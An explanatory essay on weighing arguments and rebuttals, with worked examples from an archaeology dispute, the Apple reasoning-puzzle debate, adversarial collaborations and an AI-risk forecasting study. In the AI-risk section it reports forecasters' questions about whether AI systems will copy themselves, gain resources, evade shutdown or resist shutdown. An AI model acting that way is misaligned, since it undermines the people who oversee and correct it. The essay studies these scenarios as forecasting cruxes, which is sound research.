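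After that, the curator looks for a reply. Lund may have answered in a letter to the journal or a later edition of her book. If Lund hasn't answered, the curator should try to construct the best reply for her. The curator tests the reply with the same three questions she used on the original argument. If Lund produces her field notebook, the curator checks that the entry describes the right sample. Croft has duties too because, as Slob points out, a critic who never has to defend his doubts can keep asking for reasons forever. Slob would therefore make the critic justify continued resistance once the other side has given good reasons.

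Finally, the curator says how much the rebuttal should change the conclusion. Slob treats a conclusion as the balance of the reasons for and against it, ranging from "certainly" through "possibly" to "certainly not". The curator might write that the radiocarbon date no longer supports Lund's claim, that the charter still supports it a little, and that the bridge probably did not stand in 900.

### When objections meet objections

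In a long exchange, it can be hard to keep track of which arguments still hold. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a method for working this out. His abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, and is called abstract because it leaves out the arguments' content.

The most cautious way to evaluate a framework uses two rules. An argument is accepted if it has no attackers or if all its attackers are already rejected, and it is rejected if an accepted argument attacks it. The rules are applied until nothing changes, and any remaining arguments are undecided.

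Croft's objection about the heart of the trunk attacks Lund's argument from the radiocarbon date, and Lund's notebook entry about where she cut the sample attacks Croft's objection. Nothing attacks the notebook entry, so it stands. Croft's objection therefore falls, and Lund's argument stands because that objection was the only attack on it.

Now a conservator discovers that the notebook entry describes a different pile. Call this objection D. The attacks now run D → C → B → A. D stands and defeats C, so B stands again and defeats A. A's status has reversed even though nobody has said anything new about A itself.

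Now suppose B is the argument that the bridge is later than 900 because a coin of 950 lay under one of its piles. A and B now attack only each other. Neither rule applies, because each argument has an attacker that nobody has rejected, so both remain undecided. Dung also defined a bolder way to evaluate a framework. He called a set of arguments admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. The set containing only A is admissible because A attacks B, and the set containing only B is admissible for the same reason. Someone could consistently hold either position, but the framework gives no reason to prefer one.

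The method ignores how strong the arguments are. B defeats A whether Croft examined the sample under a microscope or guessed from a photograph, and the coin and the date remain deadlocked even if one is far better evidence than the other. The method also ignores attacks that nobody has made yet, so Lund's argument counted as accepted until a timber specialist read her article. The curator can therefore use a graph to find which objections still need an answer, but not to decide how confident to be.

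### How far a belief should move

The curator needs likelihood ratios for that. Suppose that before hearing any of Lund's evidence, she puts the odds on the claim at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. She gives the radiocarbon date a likelihood ratio of 6 and the charter 2, since the charter may refer to another bridge. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she can multiply the odds by both ratios.

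| What Croft does | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 × 6 × 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Fully undercuts the date | 1/4 × 1 × 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Weakens the date to a ratio of 2 | 1/4 × 2 × 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Leaves the date intact and adds contrary evidence with a ratio of 1/6 | 1/4 × 6 × 2 × 1/6 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

In the second row, the date gives no support, but the probability stays above the original 20 per cent because the charter is still evidence. Contrary evidence with a ratio of 1/60 instead of 1/6 would cut the odds to 1 to 20, or about 5 per cent. No objection to the date could lower them that far. The third row might describe a case where Croft shows only that the builders sometimes used old heartwood, which makes the date less informative than it seemed but still useful.

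The second and fourth rows have the same result, but Lund would have to respond to them differently. If Croft has undercut the date, a sound notebook entry restores the date's ratio of 6 and brings the odds back to 3 to 1. If his contrary evidence is a chronicle describing an army that waded across the river at this spot in 920, the notebook doesn't help her, because the date already counts in full. She has to explain why the army waded.

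The calculation also depends on whether the two arguments are independent. Suppose the historian dated the charter to 895 because Lund had already dated the bridge it mentions. When Croft undercuts the radiocarbon date, he also undercuts the charter's date, and the odds return to 1 to 4. In most disputes the ratios are rough guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to treat a small correction as a refutation.

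### Apple's puzzles and the reply to them

A 2025 dispute about AI shows how the steps work on a real argument. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested large reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers, all at Apple, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap places, and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges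 stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, starting at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. When the prompt included the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size.

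Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers". The second claim is broader but more cautiously worded. Both rest on the argument that a puzzle's rules are the same at every size and the models had room to finish, so if they solve small versions and fail on large ones, their reasoning is at fault. The researchers acknowledge that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

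The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging objection is that Shojaee and colleagues marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. This objection is correct, and a revised version of the Apple paper covers only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs.

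Shojaee and colleagues answer that their conclusion does not depend on the results from the larger puzzles, because the models mostly fail from three pairs onwards, where the solution takes only 11 moves. Lawsen also writes that models scored zero for correctly recognising that the larger puzzles had no solution, but he gives no example of a model doing so.

His second objection is that the models ran out of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the Tower of Hanoi. The first version of his reply assumed that a model had to write out the complete list of moves at every step of its reasoning, which would use up an allowance of 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models don't work this way. The revised version assumes a single list at about ten tokens per move. Eight disks then need about 2,550 tokens and twelve about 41,000, so the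 models fail at eight disks even though they have enough tokens for twelve.

Lawsen accepts this and argues instead that the models stop early by choice. He quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In the first version of his paper, quoted in RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back*, he concluded that the results show that models "cannot output more tokens than their context limits allow". In the revised version, he concludes that they show only that models have "some awareness" of those limits.

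Shojaee and colleagues have a good answer to the objection about length. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically comes at around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped to save space would leave a short list of correct moves, with no illegal move in it. In Dung's terms, A is the argument from the Tower of Hanoi, B is the objection about length, and C is the evidence of early mistakes. C defeats B, so A stands. The objection is sound for puzzles of more than twelve disks, however, and the revised Apple paper leaves those out.

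In a follow-up experiment, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the same objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model no longer had to write a long answer, but it still failed consistently at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule. The experiment used only one model and ten trials at each size, but the result is hard to explain if length was the whole problem.

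Lawsen's third objection is that the models can produce a method for solving the puzzle. When asked to write a short computer program that solves it for 15 disks, several models did so with what he describes as very high accuracy, although he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. This refutes the claim that the models can't produce the method. It is weaker against Shojaee and colleagues, who note that such programs are probably in the training data, and whose models failed even when given the method. They compare using tools to a student answering an integration question with software when the teacher wanted to test the student's understanding of integration. Lawrence Chan, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model apart from the tools that come with it. His objection holds if the claim is about what AI systems can do, but not if it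 is about what the model can do alone.

Lawsen also objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because a Tower of Hanoi solution is long but each move is easy to work out. Shojaee and colleagues largely accept this in their revised version, saying that they use size to compare performance within a puzzle, not between puzzles. A related objection is that the Blocks World prompt specified the shortest solution, although any valid one counted as correct. Finding the shortest is much harder, so the models may have worked on something that earned no credit. Shojaee and colleagues don't address this point in their revised paper's list of replies to critics. Lawsen does not discuss Checker Jumping, where the models fail at a puzzle that takes 24 moves.

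### What remained of the claim

The first part of Apple's conclusion still holds in a narrower form. In mid-2025, several leading models made mistakes in long, exact sequences of moves, well before they reached their output limits and even when they were given the method. Readers who already believed this had little reason to change their minds after the reply.

The suggestion of a fundamental barrier is much weaker. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, and it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size makes the puzzle easy, because any number of pairs can cross by repeating a routine in which two pairs go over and one comes back. But the model also had little trouble with a boat for two, which includes the three-pair puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues cite in their defence. The puzzles it found hardest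 had only four or five pairs, with a boat for three. A failure that one model of the same year did not share is poor evidence of a barrier common to all of them.

The sudden drop in accuracy is not strong evidence of a barrier either, because even a small error rate makes failure likely over enough moves. A model that got each move right 99 per cent of the time would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, in about 73 per cent of attempts, the eight-disk puzzle in about 8 per cent, and the nine-disk puzzle in fewer than 1 per cent, although its reasoning was no worse on the later moves. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, which can cause such errors. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out this source by switching the randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, which still failed at eight disks, but a model can make errors at a steady rate without any randomness. A constant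 error rate doesn't fit all the results, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at five disks and failed within a few moves in River Crossing. But it could explain much of how sharply accuracy drops in the Tower of Hanoi.

Later studies give mixed evidence. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses language models to complete a task on the scale of the twenty-disk puzzle, just over a million moves, without a mistake, though this result is for the system rather than a model working alone. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) covers nine families of puzzles and models including GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2, and still reports limits that come with complexity. Companies have since released newer models, so none of these results shows where the limit lies for the best models of October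 2026, or whether they have one on puzzles of this size.

### Common failures

Many people who argued about the Apple paper were arguing about a claim it didn't make. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes one entrepreneur as saying Apple had proved that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all". This is easy to refute, because in the paper, Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty. But refuting this weaker version of the argument leaves the published one unanswered.

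Others attacked something the argument did not depend on. Lawsen later explained that his reply was a joke, and according to The Decoder it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he had intended "obvious satire" and realised he had "messed up" when he learned that researchers often have to review submissions of about the same quality. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, uses the joke and the mathematical errors to dismiss the reply. The errors do matter to the objection about length. But none of Lawsen's objections depends on his intentions, and six pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three even if he was joking.

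Refuting an argument also does not show that its conclusion is false. RCR Wireless confused the two when it covered Lawsen's reply to Apple and announced that "AI reasoning works, Apple's reasoning doesn't". Even if all of Lawsen's objections had held, they would have shown only that Apple's experiments failed to establish a limit. To show that reasoning works on large puzzles, someone would have to get models to solve them. Similarly, a failed rebuttal leaves the original argument exactly as strong as it was before.

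Marcus counts having the last word as a win. He had published an essay answering seven objections to the Apple paper, and he writes that nobody has produced a convincing reply although about 90,000 people have read it. He suspects that his opponents have no good answer. He may be right, but most essays get no careful reply whether they are right or wrong, so the silence is little evidence either way. The last word also may not last long. By 21 June 2025, Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) was reporting another paper, "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking". Later papers also don't always take account of earlier corrections. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), from October, still assumes that a model must write out the full list of moves at every step, an assumption that Lawsen had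 dropped in June.

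## How opponents can agree on a test in advance

The dispute over Apple's puzzles went from paper to reply to counter-reply within weeks. The opponents had not agreed beforehand what result would change their minds, so each side could decide how much a new result mattered after seeing it. In adversarial collaboration, which is meant to prevent this, opponents first agree on how to test their disagreement and then do the research together.

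Lund and Croft could agree that a diver will bring up three piles that still have their bark, and that a laboratory neither of them works with will date the outermost rings. Croft would accept Lund's claim if the builders felled all three trees well before 900, and Lund would withdraw it if they felled all three later. They would also have to decide in advance what to make of a mixed result, and whether the builders might have reused timber from an older bridge, because otherwise whoever dislikes the dates will raise these points afterwards.

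### What the opponents agree on beforehand

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, identify what seems to be the first explicit case of such a collaboration, a 1988 study by Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke. Latham and Erez had separately studied whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. Erez had found that they do, and Latham had found little difference. With Locke as mediator, they listed how their experiments differed and designed new ones to find out which differences mattered. The main one was how the experimenters had assigned goals to people who had no say in them. Erez's experimenters only stated the goal, while Latham's also gave a reason for it. People who heard a reason did about as well as people who had helped choose their goals.

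The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later championed the method as an alternative to the usual critique, reply and rejoinder, and it is now common in psychology. Typically, each side first shows that it can describe the other's view fairly. The opponents then look for an outcome that their theories predict differently, and each says which results would lower its confidence. They design the study together and often preregister it, recording their predictions and analysis plan before they see the data. An ordinary experiment can also test one theory against another. Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations of 1919, for example, tested Einstein's theory of gravity against Newton's. But in an ordinary experiment, the defenders of the theories don't have to commit to anything beforehand.

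Agreeing on a fair test can take a lot of work. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe a dispute among psychologists over whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, the two are equally rigid, or extremists on both sides are the rigid ones. The team included researchers who had published in favour of each answer. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and rejected any that even one of them considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. The team then tried out pairs of political statements on about 2,000 people and kept only pairs that every member thought fair.

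This procedure lets each opponent veto the test, but not the result. The drawback is that the result holds for only one of the 44 measures. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from the INTREPID collaboration on theories of consciousness, describes another drawback. Each theory has to predict something about each experiment. A theory with few implications for an experiment needs extra assumptions to yield a prediction, so its defenders may have little confidence in that prediction and can easily give it up. Researchers looking for a question that every theory answers can also end up with one that is peripheral to all of them.

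Bowes and colleagues deliberately did not specify how large a difference between groups would have to be to matter, because they considered any cut-off arbitrary and earlier research offered no clear benchmark. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and extremists were slightly more rigid than moderates in some comparisons. The team concluded that broad claims about a strong link between ideology and rigidity are probably unwarranted. But a researcher who had predicted that conservatives would be more rigid and one who had predicted no difference worth mentioning could both claim to be right, which a threshold fixed beforehand would have made harder.

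Mediators do different jobs in different projects. Locke helped work out why two sets of results differed. In the study of rigidity, the moderator stayed out of the design and did all the data analysis. A researcher with a stake in the outcome could most easily have influenced it at that stage. A mediator can also settle disputes about procedure, but doesn't normally rule on who was right.

### What happened when the results came in

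In 2001 Barbara Mellers arbitrated between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a politically active woman called Linda, and many people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. It cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought that people would stop making this error if they estimated frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. He also thought that some had misread "bank tellers and feminists" as including everyone who is one or the other, and he proposed two clearer wordings. Kahneman expected people to keep making the error with one of these wordings.

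In the joint experiments, people still made the error when they estimated frequencies, whichever wording they read. But when the researchers removed the filler items from the questions, the error disappeared with Hertwig's wordings. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published the findings together, but the two opponents interpreted them differently.

A dispute about income and happiness ended in agreement. Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau when he used a smartphone app to ask more than 30,000 working adults how they felt at various moments of the day. Killingsworth and Kahneman, again with Mellers, reanalysed Killingsworth's data and published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023. They found that happiness levelled off at around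 $100,000 among roughly the least happy fifth of people, but kept rising with income among the rest.

The paper also explains how each side had gone wrong. Kahneman and Deaton's yes-or-no questions could detect unhappiness but could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had looked at average happiness, which hid the unhappy group. Both sides therefore conceded something and publicly revised their views. It helped that existing data could answer the question and that neither side had to give up its own observations.

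The Cogitate collaboration, whose first results appeared in *Nature* in 2025, tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it to other regions. In integrated information theory, consciousness is the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and proponents locate it mainly towards the back of the brain. Proponents of both theories preregistered predictions with a neutral team, which then recorded brain activity in 256 people while they looked at images for varying lengths of time.

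Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the network when an image disappeared, and the team generally did not find one. The prefrontal cortex also carried only limited information about some features of the images. Proponents of integrated information theory had predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised as long as a person saw the image. Activity there lasted as long as the image did, but the team did not find the sustained synchronisation.

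Neither camp abandoned its theory. Proponents pointed to the predictions that had succeeded and looked for limitations in the measurements or design that might explain the failures. In September 2023, after the team had announced preliminary results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and arguing that the experiments had not tested its core ideas. If they were right about the experiments, the results could only be weak evidence for or against the theory. Still, because of the neutral team, neither camp could deny having made the predictions that failed.

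In *How do scientific views change?*, Nelson Cowan and colleagues (2020) reflect on a collaboration in which three laboratories with different theories of working memory (the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once) spent several years running joint, preregistered experiments. The senior researchers did not give up their theories for an opponent's. Cowan and colleagues argue that this is the usual outcome, but that the theories grow more alike because they must all explain the same accepted evidence.

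*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations thought the work had changed their own beliefs or their opponent's. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated. One scholar in the last group said the studies had shown when his or her own intuition held and when the collaborator's did. These are self-reports, so they may overstate or understate how much anyone's beliefs changed.

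### Disputes that no experiment can decide

Philosophers and theoretical physicists often can't test their disagreements. McQueen and Müller, who work on the foundations of physics, propose a five-step template for such cases, in which an advocate defends a theory and a critic attacks it. The "theory" may also be an argument, a proof or a policy proposal.

First, the advocate and the critic identify the theory's weak points and what kind of argument would change either person's view. Second, the critic has to "steelman" the theory by stating its strongest version in their own words, and practises defending it in talks or discussions. The advocate checks that the critic has understood it. Third, the critic develops objections under the advocate's supervision, so that none depends on a misreading. Fourth, the advocate answers the objections using only ideas already present in published work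 on the theory. The two repeat the third and fourth steps until they reach the fifth, a resolution.

A disagreement over an objection can be resolved if either the critic concedes that the theory survives without revision, provided that the defence required a new and non-obvious argument, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs revisions or new concepts. A single collaboration can produce both results for different objections. Either result meets McQueen and Müller's condition for success, that the collaboration produces insights well beyond the existing literature. The advocate doesn't have to abandon the theory, and the critic can remain sceptical. If the advocate can answer every objection with familiar arguments, the collaboration has not yet succeeded.

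McQueen and Müller developed the template through two projects. In the first, McQueen defended a proposal he had developed with the philosopher David Chalmers about how consciousness might cause quantum states to collapse. Müller questioned whether anyone could still test it. With Ian Durham as mediator, they worked through a very simple case and found that the proposal needed surprisingly many extra terms for the rate of collapse to reflect qualitative differences between conscious states. In the second project, they exchanged roles, and McQueen examined a theory of Müller's.

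If the advocate resolves the disagreement by revising the theory, the objection succeeded against the published version. If the critic resolves it by conceding, the objection failed but exposed a gap in the published defence. Both verdicts are provisional, because the template only covers what the critic or advocate could do in the time available. The participants also decide whether an argument is new enough, and they have a reason to say that it is, since otherwise they have nothing to publish. An outside reviewer could check whether the argument is new enough.

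### Forecasters and specialists on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to a question that no experiment can answer yet, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

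The project followed a forecasting tournament in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament did not bring specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) materially closer, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the case for worrying about AI, and the new project was designed partly to check this.

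The project had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

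The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Even the concerned group's small change was not all due to the discussion. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of those said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI just after GPT-4 came out. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

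Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the other group's own. Both groups said, for example, that the sceptics consider it very hard to kill everyone, and that the concerned group considers it very hard to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

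The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 per cent. Sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and concerned participants a 40 per cent chance, of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a halving of the population. But the groups expected events to unfold at very different speeds. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

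Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups differed on what counts as good evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. One reader of the summary suggested that the concerned group may rely on theory because it is predicting a break with history and so has little other evidence to use. This could explain why the group argues as it does, but it doesn't show whether the arguments are good enough.

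### How much a crux is worth

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Forecasters then estimated how likely each of the most promising ones was to come true, usually by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. From their answers, the researchers calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if it did not. In their example, Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and that this would raise the chance of a catastrophe to 28 per cent. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 15.7 per cent if AI does not show this by 2030, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20.

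The value of information of a crux is how much a forecaster expects to learn from its answer. The study's worked figures match a standard measure of uncertainty. If someone gives an event a probability *p*, their uncertainty is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

with logarithms to base 10. It is zero when they are certain and greatest when *p* is one half. Alice's uncertainty is now *H*(0.20), or about 0.2173. After she learns the answer, it will be *H*(0.28) with probability 0.35 and *H*(0.157) with probability 0.65, an average of about 0.2128. The crux is therefore worth 0.0045 to her, or 2.1 per cent of what she would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. This was close to the median value of the concerned group's better cruxes.

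A crux can inform two people without bringing them closer together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated its value of discrimination, which measures how much less the two expect to disagree once they know the answer. In another of their examples, Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 per cent and Bob at 40 per cent. Both think that extinction is 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 per cent likely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and Bob 44 per cent. Their disagreement about extinction comes only from their disagreement about growth, so learning whether the growth happened would remove almost all of it.

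None of the real cruxes came close to this. The table gives each group's median answers for five of them. The medians may come from different people, so the numbers in a row need not be consistent with each other the way one person's forecasts should be.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
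| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a solution in principle to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 23.8% |
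| | Sceptics | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| | Sceptics | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The first row gives the best crux for reducing disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to narrow the gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. If evaluators such as the research organisation METR do find these abilities, the median sceptic's forecast rises tenfold, but only to 1 per cent. If they don't, the concerned group becomes a little less worried because years of progress will have passed without the danger appearing.

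Part of the reason is that someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it above 1 per cent, since 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes some large updates look small. A rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10, which is substantial evidence, but it hardly changes a gap of more than 20 points.

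For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people who currently share its view would change their minds. The sceptics would not change their median forecast at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants probably trust people who share their view to notice important new evidence, although they may also simply defer to their peers. Either way, we can use such a question to predict that someone will change their mind without identifying the evidence that would justify it.

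Some popular topics, including US economic growth and a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release, had no value to the median member of either group. Poor wording may explain some of these results. Both groups cared whether AI systems tend to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their final goals, but a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this had no value. One participant thought this would be too easy to demonstrate, and another objected that the answer would depend on who judged the papers.

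The organisers chose a small number of participants for their views, so the study does not show how AI researchers or forecasters in general would respond. Most of the cruxes will not resolve until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that have already been scored, so these scores give little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100.

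### Using AI to find a test

People may also be wrong about what their disagreement depends on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability in language models. The researchers had a model forecast the same event many times and compared its forecasts in pairs. They defined a crux as a factual question on which two forecasts disagreed and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing the forecasts.

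The predictions were poor. The researchers pooled the predicted and actual cruxes and grouped those that meant the same thing. Across 59 college basketball games, only 13.4 per cent of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39.2 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels. Across 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 per cent. For one game, the model predicted that its forecasts would differ over whether free throws would be decisive, but one of the actual cruxes was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

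In the basketball test, the model had read all the reports its forecasts were based on, so missing information can't explain that result. But Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, and the ones the model missed may have been unimportant. They also didn't test people. Still, their method suggests a check that human opponents could use. A mediator could ask Lund and Croft what they disagree about, and also compare their written arguments and mark where the two rely on different facts.

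In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to help with a dispute among psychologists about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display. In particular, the psychologists disagreed about whether people overestimate that share more when the group is also a minority where they live. The models extracted the competing claims from the published debate, organised them and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which showed that people do overestimate more when the group is a local minority. When the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues did not compare this with a collaboration without AI, so it is unclear how much the models contributed.

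### When an agreed test is worth its cost

An adversarial collaboration can take months or years, so opponents should first check whether a quicker test would settle the disagreement. If Lund's field notebook shows where she cut the sample, she and Croft can settle his objection to her radiocarbon date without a diver.

If they still disagree about the age of the bridge, each should write down how likely each result is and what they would believe after it. Suppose Lund gives her claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and Croft gives it 20 per cent. Both say they would move to 95 per cent if the piles are early and to 5 per cent if they are late. Lund must then expect early piles with a probability of about 94 per cent, and Croft with a probability of about 17 per cent. Because they agree on what each result would mean, the test should bring them together whichever result they get. If Croft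 would stay at 20 per cent either way, raising the piles might inform other archaeologists, but it would not resolve his disagreement with Lund.

Agreeing on a test may be worthwhile even if neither side changes its mind, because a museum or a government that has to act can use results that both sides accept as fair. Even a study that identifies no good test can be useful to them, provided that it costs little compared with the decision. The AI risk project left the two groups far apart, but it gave anyone planning further research a reason to prefer evaluations of dangerous abilities to statistics on economic growth.

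## How to judge a public debate

Opponents who can't agree on a test sometimes debate in public instead. Suppose the museum invites Lund and Croft to debate whether the bridge stood in 900. It could ask the audience to vote before and after, which would measure how far the debate moved the people who came. It could appoint one or two judges, whose verdict would show what they concluded after hearing both sides at length. Or it could ask Lund whether Croft has changed her mind, which would show whether he persuaded the person with the most reason to resist him. These results are evidence about the bridge's age only if true claims are easier to argue for than false ones.

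### Audience votes

The Munk Debates, a public debate series in Toronto, choose winners by vote swing, the change in the audience's vote from before a debate to after it. On 22 June 2023 the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion, 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they were prepared to change their minds.

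The voting system failed during the final vote, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reported a final vote of 61 to 39, based on the video, but a reader of his post later found a tally of 64 to 36 on the organisers' website. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of 3 points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. After an earlier debate in the series, between Steve Bannon and David Frum in 2018, the organisers announced that Bannon had swayed the audience, then admitted the next day that there had been no net change.

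It is unclear how many people answered the emails, and a swing this small could come from a difference in response rates alone. Suppose that 1,000 people voted beforehand, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and that nobody changed their mind. If 448 of the supporters and 252 of the opponents then answered the email, the result would be 64 to 36. The response rates would be 67 and 76 per cent, an unsurprising difference between two groups.

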